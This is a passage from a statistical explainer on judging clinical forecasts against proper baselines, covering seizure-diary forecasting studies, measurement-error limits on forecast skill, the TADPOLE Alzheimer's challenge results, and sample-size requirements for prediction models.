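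The researchers compared it with a moving average, the share of the past 84 days on which the person had a seizure. A similar baseline in their earlier study had counted seizures instead of days. The new baseline was harder to beat because counting seizures overstates the daily risk for people whose seizures come in bursts. For someone who had 28 seizures on just two of the 84 days, counting seizures would give a daily risk of 33%, while counting days would give 2%.

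The network had an AUC of 0.82 over all patients' days, close to the earlier study's 0.86, but so did the moving average. The network's Brier skill score against the moving average was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.02. Even with only 25 patients, this interval leaves little room for a useful improvement in the pooled score. The network was more accurate than the moving average for nine of the patients.

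The researchers shuffled the network's forecasts among all patients and days and used the shuffled forecasts as the baseline. The network's skill against this baseline was 0.53, which most readers would consider a clear success.

### Pooled scores and scores for each patient

Two invented patients, much like Hamill and Juras's warm and cold islands, can show where such numbers come from. One has seizures at random on 10% of days and the other on 70%, and a forecaster gives each patient their own rate every day. These forecasts have no skill within either patient, but they look good in the pooled scores:

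| Score | Two fixed rates (invented patients) | Neural network (25 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Skill against forecasts shuffled across patients | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The pooled AUC is high because in about two-thirds of pairs, the seizure day belongs to the patient with frequent seizures and the seizure-free day to the other patient. The skill is high because shuffling often gives the 10% forecast to the patient with frequent seizures and the 70% forecast to the other patient. The network's pooled scores contain no evidence that it had learned more than each patient's seizure rate, although the resemblance between the columns doesn't prove that it hadn't.

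Scoring each patient separately removes this advantage. When Goldenholz and colleagues shuffled each patient's forecasts only among that patient's own days, the median skill fell from 0.53 to 0.00. The average AUC within patients was 0.43 for both the network and the moving average.

Even when seizures are random, a moving average can score an AUC below 0.5, the value expected from guessing. This happens because a seizure raises the average only on the days after it. Suppose a patient has one seizure in the test period, and no other seizure enters or leaves the 84-day window. Every later day then gets a higher forecast than the seizure day, and every earlier day gets the same forecast. The AUC therefore can't exceed 0.5, and it averages 0.25 over all the days on which the seizure could have fallen. The leave-one-out results in the previous section had a similar bias, because those averages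 also left out the day being tested. The bias shrinks as the test period and the number of seizures grow. It may also have affected the network, which used the same diary history. The AUC of 0.43 is poor evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were misleading.

In one of the paper's additional analyses, the researchers used diaries from the three months before enrolment, which let them include 31 patients, and the network beat both baselines in the pooled scores. But the recorded seizure rates before enrolment were much lower, probably because patients had not been writing everything down. An 84-day average adapts slowly when recording suddenly improves, while a network can give recent days more weight. The gain may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than any ability to anticipate seizures. The researchers also noticed that the network handled runs of seizures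 over several days better than the moving average did, which would be an advantage if a larger study confirmed it.

### Why shuffled forecasts are easy to beat

Many seizure studies test whether a model is "better than chance" by shuffling its forecasts within each patient. Shuffling keeps the average and spread of the forecasts but breaks their match with the outcomes. On average, shuffling raises the Brier score by twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes. A model with any positive covariance therefore scores better than chance, however unrealistic its probabilities are.

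Suppose a patient has seizures on 10% of days. A model forecasts a 50% risk on half of the days and 10% on the other half. The true risks are 14% and 6%, respectively. The model's Brier score is 0.154. Shuffling its forecasts gives 0.170, so over a long enough test the model is significantly better than chance. But a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.090. The model detects a real difference in risk, but the constant forecast gives the patient more accurate probabilities.

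Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Necessary for seizure forecasting outcome metrics*, compared a 90-day moving average with a baseline that shuffled the true record of days with and without seizures. They used 3,994 Seizure Tracker diaries, the diaries of 2,350 users of a seizure-detecting wristband, and simulated diaries. The moving average did as well as the baseline or better on every measure in all three collections.

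For the Brier score, this result was almost certain in advance. A shuffled record forecasts a seizure with probability 1 on random days and 0 on the rest, so its expected Brier score is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the patient's seizure rate. That is twice the score of forecasting p every day, and any forecast near p will beat it. Chang and colleagues make a stronger, practical argument for the moving average, which a patient can calculate from past days alone, while shuffling requires the full set of forecasts. They also argue that a method that beats chance but not the moving average has no clinical use, because the simpler forecast is already available.

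A shuffled comparison tests only whether the forecasts have any relation to the timing of seizures, which can matter to a biologist. Most published successes are of this kind. *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*, a pilot study by Xiong and colleagues, reviews wearable-device studies in which forecasts beat chance for 43% of participants in one study, five of six in another, and all eleven in a third. It also tested its own forecasts on blinded, prospective data, a stronger design than most. But beating chance in this sense does not show that a forecast improves on the patient's usual rate.

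### Five models against the moving average

In February 2026, Chang, Moss and colleagues, in *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, published a much larger test. They had 5,501 past diaries from Seizure Tracker, trained and tuned their models on 4,400 of them, and kept 1,101 for the test. They added 36 patients from two prospective studies in which staff checked every week that the diaries were complete. (One of these had the same five-month length as the study by Goldenholz and colleagues, and came from the same hospital, so the two sets of prospective results may overlap.)

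The baseline was the share of the past 90 days on which the patient had a seizure. The researchers call it the Napkin method because a patient could work it out on a napkin. They required a model to beat it across the range of seizure frequencies on three measures: the Brier score, the AUC, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the days with the highest forecasts contain seizures. Separating patients by frequency matters because the Brier score depends strongly on how common seizures are.

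To give the models a fair chance, the researchers trained separate versions of four of the five for nine levels of seizure frequency. The fifth, the Cycle model, fits repeating rhythms to each patient's record and used the whole past diary instead of 90 days. None of the five met the requirement, and retraining four of them to forecast only the most severe seizures didn't change that.

The paper also reports how many patients had an AUC significantly better than shuffled forecasts. About 5% would do so by luck.

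| Forecast | Method | Held-out diaries | Prospective patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Share of seizure days in the past 90 | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Cycle | Combines rhythms found in past seizures | 26.9% | 13.8% |
| Point-process model | Regression on the patient's recent history | 46.9% | 12.5% |
| Perceptron | Very simple neural network | 50.6% | 11.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network with eight hidden layers | 51.7% | 9.4% |
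| Convolutional network | Neural network that searches for short patterns | 52.7% | 13.9% |

Even the moving average, the simplest method, had a significantly better Brier score than shuffled forecasts in all 36 prospective patients, but it had a significantly better AUC in only 11% of them. Shuffling a forecast's own values could hardly produce such different shares, because both scores depend on how well the forecasts match the seizures. The researchers may have shuffled the seizure record again, which would make the Brier score test easy for any steady forecast to pass.

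Some models may have found extra signal in the held-out diaries. The perceptron and the convolutional network had significantly different AUCs from the moving average, and the shares in the table suggest theirs were slightly higher. The point-process model and the multilayer perceptron had better precision–recall results for patients with few seizures. These gains were small, did not extend to the other measures, and did not reappear in the prospective patients. Only the Cycle model differed significantly from the moving average on all three measures, and it did worse on each.

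The requirement is strict because a model with a small but real advantage could fail it in a frequency group with only a few patients. Among the prospective patients, one group had a single member and another had none. The results are strong evidence that these models offer no large or consistent gain for daily forecasts from diaries. The models might still rank the days slightly better, and the results do not cover models that use brain recordings or other measurements.

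### The dispute over seizure cycles

The poor result for the Cycle model was the most contentious, because many epilepsy researchers consider cycles the most promising basis for forecasts. In some patients, seizures tend to occur at certain times of day or at a certain point in a cycle of days or weeks. In 2020, *Forecasting cycles of seizure likelihood*, by Karoly, Cook and colleagues, introduced a forecasting method based on this pattern. The program finds the periods that best fit a patient's past seizures and projects them forward.

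Stirling and colleagues, who work with this method, responded to the five-model study with their own results. The table gives approximate AUCs as quoted in the reply by Chang, Moss and colleagues, *Deployable seizure forecasting requires clinically meaningful performance*. Some patients had EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and others had only diaries.

| Patients | Forecast | Cycle | Moving average |
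|---|---|---|---|
| 24 with EEG | Hourly | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 24 with EEG | Daily | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 808 with diaries | Hourly | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 808 with diaries | Daily | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Forecasts based on cycles have a large advantage at the hourly scale, but the moving average is a weak baseline there. It barely changes between 3 am and 3 pm, so it doesn't reflect that a patient's seizures usually happen during sleep. The patient's own seizure rate at each hour of the day would be a better baseline, and it is almost as easy to calculate. If the cycle-based forecasts also beat that rate, their advantage would have to come from the longer rhythms.

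The daily figures are closer to the question in the five-model study. An AUC of 0.58 is only modestly better than guessing, but it contradicts the earlier finding that cycles ranked the days less accurately than the moving average did.

Chang and colleagues reply that they used unaltered code from the laboratory that developed the method, so the difference probably lies in the patients. They also want Stirling and colleagues to exclude people who have seizures on more than half of days, since a daily forecast is of little use to them. That would remove 101 of the 808 diary users and 8 of the 24 patients with EEG.

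Differences between the patients are a plausible explanation, because a program can't find a cycle without a fair number of seizures, and most of the test diaries in the five-model study had only one or two seizure days a month. The researchers also suggest that averaging the Cycle model's hourly risks into a daily forecast may have blurred some of the pattern. Stirling and colleagues may have handled this step differently.

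In their reply, Chang and colleagues mainly argue that the difference is too small to matter to a patient, even if it is statistically significant. They say that the cycles rank the days only slightly better and that the two methods are nearly indistinguishable in calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. They also worry that people may trust inaccurate forecasts and take risks such as driving. In the survey by Goldenholz's group, 91% of patients wanted access to forecasts, and about half said they would not mind poor ones.

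For hourly forecasts, though, a small difference in the Brier score is weak evidence against a method. Suppose a patient's risk of a seizure is 0.2% in half of all hours and 0.8% in the other half, which averages to about one seizure every eight days. A forecast that gave these risks exactly would identify a fourfold difference in risk and have an AUC of 0.65. Its Brier skill against a constant forecast of 0.5% would be only 0.002, because seizures are rare even in the higher-risk hours. A method with a similar score may therefore have detected a real difference in risk, though whether that difference is useful depends on what the patient could do with it.

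Carmo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) found this combination of results independently in *SeFEF*, which tested three simple models on wristband recordings from six patients. For hourly forecasts, their cycle model scored 0.66 on a measure similar to the AUC, which compares the share of seizures caught with the share of time spent under warning, but its Brier skill against the average seizure probability was zero. For daily forecasts the two scores were 0.47 and −0.06, and the program found usable cycles in only two of the six patients. A regression on the wristband data had a daily Brier skill of −0.38. The study was meant to demonstrate testing software rather than build the best model, and six patients are too few to settle much. Still, the results support the suspicion that cycles are more useful for choosing between hours than between days.

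### What would settle it

Stirling and colleagues showed that the Cycle method can rank hours and days better than a moving average in their own patients. Chang and colleagues showed that this does not hold for Seizure Tracker users in general. The most direct next step would be for each team to run both versions of the code on both sets of patients. If the Cycle method still beat the moving average in one set of patients but lost to it in the other, the researchers could look for the cause in seizure frequency, the regularity of the cycles, or the quality of the diaries. If the result depended on which code was used, the averaging of hourly risks would be an obvious possible cause.

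The forecasts would have to use only past data. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) studied cycles in the brain recordings of 18 patients with implanted devices. Researchers usually extract such cycles with filters that smooth each day's recording using the days before and after it, but the later days aren't available when a forecast is made. With filters that used only past data, the median AUC of hourly forecasts fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and daily forecasts no longer beat chance. The problem is most obvious for cycles in continuous recordings. The five-model study avoided it by refitting the Cycle model for each day using only earlier seizures.

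Seizures that occur at random can also appear to have cycles. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, Andrzejak and colleagues (2026) generated random seizure times and forecast them at random. The alarms covered 42% of the time but caught 79% of the seizures. A program that searches many periods will often find one that fits by chance, so the test should use seizures that occur after the program has chosen its cycles.

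The analysis should then score daily and hourly forecasts separately for each patient and include the hourly seizure rate as a baseline. It would also help to test adding the cycles to the moving average instead of replacing it. The moving average follows slow changes in how often seizures occur, and the cycles are meant to predict when they occur, so combining them could be more accurate than using either alone. If adding the cycles doesn't improve on the moving average in new data, the diaries' cycles contain little that a patient could use.

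Even if researchers agreed on the numbers, they would still have to decide how large a gain is worth having. In their review *Seizure forecasting*, Karoly, Stirling and colleagues (2026), including Goldenholz, call for prospective tests against transparent benchmarks and argue that the required accuracy depends on the use. A slight improvement might be enough to choose a good week for diagnostic monitoring in hospital, where a wrong forecast would do little harm. Changing a patient's medication based on a forecast would require much better evidence.

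## Noisy outcomes and the limit they set

Researchers scored the seizure forecasts against patients' diaries, which were sometimes incomplete, so even a perfect forecast would have looked wrong on some days. Most clinical outcomes contain some error. A patient may misread a question, or one rater may be stricter than another. A model cannot forecast such errors when they occur at random, so they set a lower limit on the error of every forecast.

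### The part of a score that nobody can forecast

A recorded score is the patient's true state plus a measurement error. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that is not measurement error. Suppose the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true state and to anything known at the forecast time. A forecast then misses the recorded score by

(true state − forecast) + measurement error.

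As in the earlier split of the variance, the product of the two parts averages zero when the sum is squared, here because the measurement error is unrelated to everything else. This leaves

expected squared error = expected squared distance from the true state + error variance.

A perfect model reduces the distance from the true state to zero, but the error variance remains.

The example from earlier sections had a within-patient variance of 25, so a forecast of each patient's true mean had an RMSE of 5.0 points. If 20 of the 25 is measurement error and only 5 is real change, even a model that predicted every patient's true state exactly on every future date would have an RMSE of √20, or 4.47 points, only about 11% lower than the personal mean's. The table shows how this limit depends on the amount of measurement error.

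| Error variance (out of 25) | Best possible skill against the personal mean | RMSE of a perfect model | RMSE of a model that explains half of the real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.24 | 3.87 |
| 12.5 | 0.50 | 3.54 | 4.33 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.47 | 4.74 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 4.90 | 4.95 |

The best possible skill is the share of within-patient variance that is real change, which is called the reliability within patients. Published reliabilities usually describe a whole sample, and they can be much higher. Suppose the variance between patients is 100 and the variance within patients is 25, of which 5 is real change and 20 is error. The questionnaire's reliability within patients is then 5/25, or 0.20, but its reliability across the whole sample is 105/125, or 0.84, which most psychologists would consider good. The personal mean already has an R² of 0.80 in this sample, so a perfect model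 could add only 0.04.

This limit applies to forecasts of the recorded score. A model near the limit may track the patient's true state closely, even if it barely beats the personal mean. Researchers can raise the best possible skill by measuring the outcome more than once and averaging the results. If the patient fills in the questionnaire four times in a week during which her true state stays the same, the error variance of the average is 5 instead of 20, and the best possible skill rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

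### Estimating the limit from repeated tests

A test-retest study gives the same people the same test twice, close enough together that their true state should not have changed. Any difference between a person's two scores is the difference between two measurement errors, and its variance is twice the error variance. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, their variance is 40, so the error variance is 20. No forecast of a single score can then have an expected RMSE below 4.47.

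If a paper gives only the reliability and the standard deviation of the scores, the error variance is

total variance × (1 − reliability).

With a total variance of 125 and a reliability of 0.84, the error variance is again 125 × (1 − 0.84) = 20. The total variance and reliability must come from the same sample, because reliability, like the intraclass correlation, rises when patients differ more from each other.

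If the tests are several months apart, some of the differences will be real change, and the estimated limit will be too high. If they are an hour apart, people may remember their answers and repeat their mistakes, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too low if staff copy yesterday's answers onto today's form, because the scores will agree perfectly even if they are wrong. If a model's error on a large set of new data is clearly below the estimated limit, either the estimate is wrong or the model had information it should not have had.

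### Why an unusual score is a poor guide to the next one

Suppose a patient scores 10 points above her mean. In the example, real change makes up a fifth of the within-patient variance, so the best guess is that 2 of the 10 points are real and 8 are error. If her true state stays the same, her next score will on average be 2 points above her mean. This is called regression to the mean. After an unusually high or low score, the next one tends to be closer to the average, even if the patient hasn't changed. People often seek help when they feel worst, so their scores tend to improve afterwards with or without treatment.

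The last-value forecast repeats all 10 points. Even if the true state never changes between visits, its expected squared error is 40, with 20 from the error in the old score and 20 from the error in the new one. Its RMSE is 6.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the personal mean. An average has a smaller error because the errors in its scores partly cancel. If the true state doesn't change, the average of the last five scores has an expected squared error of 24.

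The previous section showed that the last value beats a stable patient's mean only if the correlation between successive scores is above 0.5. If errors are independent, that correlation cannot exceed the within-patient reliability, which is the share of within-patient variance that is not error. The last value therefore cannot beat the mean if more than half of that variance is error.

### The TADPOLE challenge

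A competition on Alzheimer's disease shows how hard it can be to tell a noisy outcome from a weak model. The TADPOLE challenge asked teams to forecast the health of people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running American study. The organisers published the rules in advance, in *TADPOLE Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2018). Teams competing for the prizes had to file their forecasts by 15 November 2017. The organisers would score them against measurements that ADNI had not yet made, so nobody could tune a model to the test data.

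Nobody knew exactly when each person's next visit would be, so the teams made a forecast for every month over five years. They forecast three outcomes:

- the diagnosis, which could be cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment or probable Alzheimer's disease;
- the score on ADAS-Cog13, a cognitive test on which higher scores are worse;
- the volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks, as a percentage of the volume inside the skull.

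Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020) report the results in *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*. The 33 teams entered 92 algorithms, from linear regression to deep neural networks. Of these, 58 used each person's full history and 34 used only the latest visit. The standard training data covered 1,667 people and included brain scans, spinal fluid tests, genetic markers and cognitive tests. By April 2019, ADNI had new measurements for 219 people, after an interval of about 1.4 years.

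The organisers supplied several baselines. One repeated the measurement from the last visit. Another was a mixed-effects model that used only age. It fitted a common trend and adjusted it to each person's scores. A second version also used APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the results for forecasts based on full histories.

| Forecast | Diagnosis (AUC) | ADAS-Cog13 (MAE, points) | Ventricles (MAE, %) |
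|---|---|---|---|
| Best single entry for each outcome | 0.931 | 4.70 | 0.41 |
| Frog, the overall winner | 0.931 | 4.85 | 0.45 |
| Mixed-effects model | 0.846 | 4.19 | 0.56 |
| Mixed-effects model with APOE | 0.822 | 4.75 | 0.57 |
| Last visit | 0.774 | 7.05 | 0.63 |
| Best of the noisy copies of the last visit | 0.800 | 4.52 | 0.46 |
| Average of all entries | 0.920 | 3.75 | 0.48 |
| Median of all entries | 0.925 | 5.12 | 0.38 |

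The best entries clearly beat the baselines on diagnosis and ventricle volume. For ventricle volume, the best entry's error was 73% of the best baseline's. For diagnosis, the AUC exaggerates the gain over the baseline that repeats each person's diagnosis from the last visit. That baseline gives a single diagnosis a probability of 100%, so it cannot rank people who had the same diagnosis at that visit. On balanced accuracy, which scores only the most probable diagnosis, it reached 0.792 and the best single entry reached 0.850.

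On ADAS-Cog13, the best entry had a skill of 0.33 against the last visit but −0.12 against the mixed-effects model. For the ventricles, the figures were 0.35 and 0.27. With only the last visit as a baseline, the models would have looked about equally successful on both outcomes.

Complex methods had no visible advantage on the cognitive score. The best single entry was a mixed-effects model. Its inputs included education, APOE and signs of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The best entry that used only the latest visit was a linear model by a team from a Romanian secondary school, with an error of 4.72 points.

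The score of 4.19 needs some caution because the organisers found that version of the mixed-effects model while evaluating the entries, and they did not rank it. The version they gave the teams before the deadline, with APOE, scored 4.75, almost the same as the best entry. *TADPOLE Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020), a shorter report, draws the milder conclusion that no forecast was "considerably better" than this model. That is the fairer summary, because the contest's forecasts were supposed to be fixed in advance.

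### What "random guesswork" meant

The full report says that no single entry forecast ADAS-Cog13 significantly better than "random guesswork", meaning the noisy copies in the table. The organisers made many copies of the last-visit forecast, added random numbers to each, and reported the best score that any copy achieved. That score was 4.52 points, better than every team's entry and the original forecast's 7.05.

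Random noise centred on zero could not have done this, because it never reduces the expected absolute error. If a forecast is 5 points too low, moving it up or down by 2 points, with each equally likely, leaves an error of 3 or 7, which still averages 5. If the forecast is only 1 point too low, the same change leaves an error of 1 or 3, which raises the average to 2.

The explanation is in the description of the method. For ADAS-Cog13, the organisers added a number drawn evenly from 0 to 7. Every copy therefore forecast that people would get worse, by 3.5 points on average. (The main text instead describes 100 copies with Gaussian noise, whereas the description of the method gives 62 copies with uniform noise.)

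Choosing the luckiest copy explains only a small part of the improvement. Numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 7 have a standard deviation of about 2.0. Over 219 people, the standard deviation of a copy's MAE should therefore be no more than about 0.14 points (2.0 ÷ √219). The best of 100 copies would typically beat the average copy by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.3 points. The total improvement was 2.5 points, so about 2.2 must have come from the upward shift.

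The shift can reduce a person's expected error by at most 3.5 points, and it increases the error by 3.5 for anyone whose score stayed the same or fell. For the average error to fall by 2.2 points, at least about four in five people must have scored higher than at their last visit. This fits the organisers' finding that most algorithms underestimated the scores. The noise itself only increased the error. By the argument above, adding 3.5 to everyone's last score would have been at least as accurate as the average noisy copy, with an error of about 4.9 points or less.

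The same thing happened with ventricle volume. The organisers added between 0 and 1 percentage point to each person's last volume. The best copy had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for using the last volume unchanged, and it also beat both mixed-effects models.

The noisy copies are therefore better described as a last-value forecast with an upward trend. This is a sensible baseline for a progressive disease, although reporting only the best copy gives it an unfair advantage, because that copy was chosen with hindsight. The teams' failure to beat this baseline is informative, but calling it "random guesswork" makes their forecasts sound worse than they were.

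### Why the average of all entries did better

The average of all the entries had an error of 3.75 points, lower than any single entry or baseline. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that different methods have different biases, which partly cancel when averaged. That is plausible, but the median of the entries should benefit in a similar way, and its error was 5.12 points.

Seven very bad entries, with average errors between 11.6 and 28.5 points, may explain the difference. Their forecasts were probably too high, because most of the 219 people were cognitively normal or mildly impaired, and their scores were too low for a forecast to be that far below them. If all seven entries were too high, they raised the average forecast by about two points and hardly changed the median. Most of the other forecasts were too low, so this would have made the average more accurate by luck.

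The organisers' check on outside data gives this explanation some support. They used patients from a completed drug trial but could not rerun the teams' programs, so they gave each trial patient the forecasts for the most similar ADNI participant. The average of the entries had an error of 7.45 points, compared with 6.39 for the median. The mixed-effects model, which had done so well in the main test, had an error of 10.09, compared with 8.88 for the last visit. This check reveals little about how good the baselines are, since even the "last visit" was the matched participant's and not the patient's own. But it provides no evidence that the average or the mixed-effects model would do as well in other patients.

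### Noise, a general rise or too little time

Measurement error is an obvious possible cause of the poor results on ADAS-Cog13. *Administration and scoring variance on the ADAS-Cog* surveyed 26 raters at a clinical trials meeting and found notable differences in the forms they used and in how they gave and scored the test.

Marinescu and colleagues also point to low reliability between visits, citing *Examining the reliability of ADAS-Cog change scores* (Grochowalski, Liu and Siedlecki, 2015).

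Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. No forecast can beat the limit set by measurement error except by chance, so the average entry's error of 3.75 points suggests that the limit was no higher than about that. The best single entry's error was almost a point higher, so at least some of it was avoidable in principle, even if nobody knew how to avoid it in 2017.

The general rise in scores probably accounts for much of this avoidable error. Some of the rise may have been real decline, but 84% of the test group was cognitively normal or mildly impaired, and the organisers counted only 18 people who had moved to a worse diagnosis. Practice effects, which the organisers mention as a possible difficulty, should have lowered the scores. A change in how staff gave or scored the test could have raised them. *Administration and scoring variance on the ADAS-Cog* (2008) reported differences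 between raters that make this conceivable, but the organisers did not test it. Whatever its cause, a rise shared by most people favours any forecast that happens to be high, so the ranking on ADAS-Cog13 is weak evidence about which method best predicts an individual's decline.

The short follow-up made the noise matter more. Suppose people's true rates of decline have a standard deviation of 1 point per year, and each score has an error variance of 10. After 1.4 years, the real differences in decline have a variance of about 2. The change between two scores contains two measurement errors, with a combined variance of 20, so only 9% of the variance in observed change comes from real differences. After five years, the real differences have a variance of 25, and their share rises to 56%. If slow change was the main problem, good models should increasingly outperform the baselines as the follow-up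 gets longer. The organisers planned to repeat the evaluation with later data, which would test this.

This also helps explain the better results on the other outcomes. Ventricle volume is measured from a scan and tends to grow steadily, so past measurements can show a person's rate of change. In TADPOLE, entries that used summaries of each person's history, such as slopes, tended to forecast ventricle volume better. A diagnosis has only three categories, and small fluctuations in a person's condition usually leave it unchanged. Clinical diagnoses often disagree with what pathologists find after death, but the teams had to forecast the clinician's diagnosis, correct or not.

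A typical error on ADAS-Cog13 was 4.70 points, which is as large as a moderate deterioration. *Minimal clinically important difference in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of how much change patients and clinicians notice, gives 2 points on this test as a minimal deterioration and 4 to 5 points as a moderate one. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on using cognitive scores to select patients for trials and to measure whether a drug works. The argument is stronger for selection, which depends on forecasts for individuals. A drug trial compares the averages of two groups, and random errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of people.

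### Tests in other groups of patients

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, examined whether strong models from this line of work perform well outside ADNI. They trained five models on ADNI data and tested them on 2,312 people from studies in Australia, Singapore and the United States. Three of the models were versions of Frog, the TADPOLE winner. Each model used the first half of a person's visits to forecast the second half. Some of the studies had not used ADAS-Cog13, so the researchers instead forecast the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a shorter cognitive test scored from 0 to 30.

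Within ADNI, the five models had similar errors on the MMSE, between 1.82 and 1.98 points, with no significant differences between them. Their AUCs for diagnosis differed much more, from 0.85 to 0.95. In the other studies, MMSE errors ranged from 1.31 to 2.98 points, and a neural-network version of Frog ranked best overall. The original Frog method had an AUC for diagnosis of 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in Singapore, but only 0.70 in the American study.

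The researchers also removed one kind of input at a time from the neural network. Without past MMSE scores, its error in the Singapore data rose from 2.67 to 6.81 points. Without brain scans, its MMSE error rose by only 2% to 6% across the three studies. Most of the model's accuracy on this test therefore came from information that a simple forecast could also use. But Zhang and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so their main results do not show whether any would beat a person's last MMSE score or a mixed-effects model.

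Researchers could add those two baselines without collecting new data. To find out how close the models are to the limit, they would need a retest study, in which some participants take the cognitive test twice within a few weeks. If the best model's error were already close to the limit, researchers would gain more from averaging repeated tests than from building another model.

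## Too few data and too many differences between patients

Measurement error limits the accuracy of even a perfect model. Developers of real models must also estimate each predictor's weight from a limited number of observations, and errors in those weights add to the forecast error. If the predictors are weak, this added error can exceed the error they remove, making the model less accurate than an average that doesn't use them.

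### When estimation error cancels the signal

Suppose a symptom score has a variance of 100 across patients, and ten predictors truly explain 5% of it. With the correct weights, a linear regression would reduce the expected squared error from 100 to 95. But the weights come from n training patients, so chance makes each of them slightly wrong. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) includes a proof of what this costs when the predictors are normally distributed. After a small adjustment for the regression's constant term, the added squared error for p predictors is

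unexplained variance × p ÷ (n − p − 2).

With 202 patients this is 95 × 10 ÷ 190 = 5, exactly as much as the predictors had gained. On new patients, the regression and the mean then have the same expected error. (Both also have to estimate the average level from the training data. This multiplies both errors by (n + 1)/n and cancels out of the comparison.)

In general, the two forecasts tie when the share of variance gained, R², equals the share lost, (1 − R²) × p ÷ (n − p − 2). Solving for n gives

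n = 2 + p ÷ R².

R² here is the share of variance that the predictors would explain with the correct weights. It is usually lower than the R² a model reaches on its training data. The result also follows from Stein's formula, an older correction for the accuracy a regression loses on new data. *Factors Predicting Conviction in Stranger Rape Cases* applied this formula to a model of jury verdicts.

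A model whose ten predictors explain 20% of the variance needs 52 patients to predict as well as the mean. If they explain half of it, the model needs only 22. The formula also applies to a model of one patient's days. With 14 predictors and 30 days, the true R² would have to be 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 to match the patient's own mean. DeMasi and colleagues had about 15 predictors from phone location and as few as 30 days for some participants, and it would be surprising if location explained half of the variation in anyone's mood. The real requirement is probably higher, because the formula assumes independent observations. Consecutive days resemble each other, so 30 of them usually contain less information than 30 unrelated days.

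None of this is visible in the training data. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) shows that when a regression with d estimated weights is fitted to n patients, its expected training error is (1 − d/n) times the unexplained variance. A regression with a constant term and ten useless predictors, fitted to 30 patients, therefore has an expected training error of 63% of the outcome's true variance, but its expected error on new patients is 161%. Predicting the mean outcome of the same 30 patients gives errors of 97% and 103%.

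### What a penalty can do

Lasso, elastic net and ridge regression penalize large weights, which moves the forecasts towards the mean of the training data. A simplified version keeps a fixed share of each forecast's distance from the mean. The ideal share is the variance that the predictors explain, divided by the sum of that variance and the added error. In the example of ten predictors that explain 5% of the variance, the added error with 202 patients is also 5%, so the ideal share is 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or one half. The table continues this example.

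| Patients | Added error | Skill without a penalty | Ideal share to keep | Skill with the ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52.8 | −0.48 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 10.8 | −0.06 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| 202 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.046 |

With the ideal share, the model never does worse than the mean, but with 30 patients its predictions are practically the mean. The penalty prevents the damage from bad weights but can't supply the information needed for good ones. When a penalised model merely matches a patient's average, the predictors may be uninformative or the data too few, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

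In practice, researchers also have to estimate the size of the penalty. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, guidance published in 2020 by Riley, Ensor and colleagues, warns that these estimates are unreliable in small samples. If a model looks excellent on its training data by luck, the estimated penalty is typically too small. The right penalty is therefore hardest to estimate in small datasets, where it is needed most.

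### How many patients the guidance asks for

For many years, the usual rule for yes-or-no outcomes was ten events per predictor, so a model of heart attacks with ten predictors needed data on 100 heart attacks. Riley and colleagues replace this with calculations that also depend on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors are likely to work. For a continuous outcome, such as a symptom score, the sample should be large enough to

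- estimate the average outcome precisely;
- estimate the typical size of the model's errors to within 10%, which takes 234 people plus one per predictor;
- keep the necessary shrinkage of the forecasts towards the mean to 10% or less;
- keep R² on the training data within 0.05 of its value on new data.

The third criterion is usually the most demanding when predictors are weak. *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes as

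n = p ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)],

where S is the share of each forecast's distance from the mean that should survive, normally at least 0.9. For ten predictors and an R² of 0.05, the answer is about 1,750 people. (The version for continuous outcomes gives about 1,360.) The break-even formula gave 202. A study can therefore have far fewer patients than the guidance recommends and still beat the mean, but much of its predictors' value will be lost.

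The worked examples in the guidance show how much the required sample size depends on the strength of the predictors. A model for fat-free body mass in children, with 20 predictors and an expected R² of 0.90, needs only 254 participants. A model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that affects about 5% of the women the model is meant for, needs 5,249 participants if the researchers consider 30 predictors and expect them to explain 15% of the variability. With 20 predictors, it needs 3,500. The number of predictors includes every one that the researchers try, even those they later drop.

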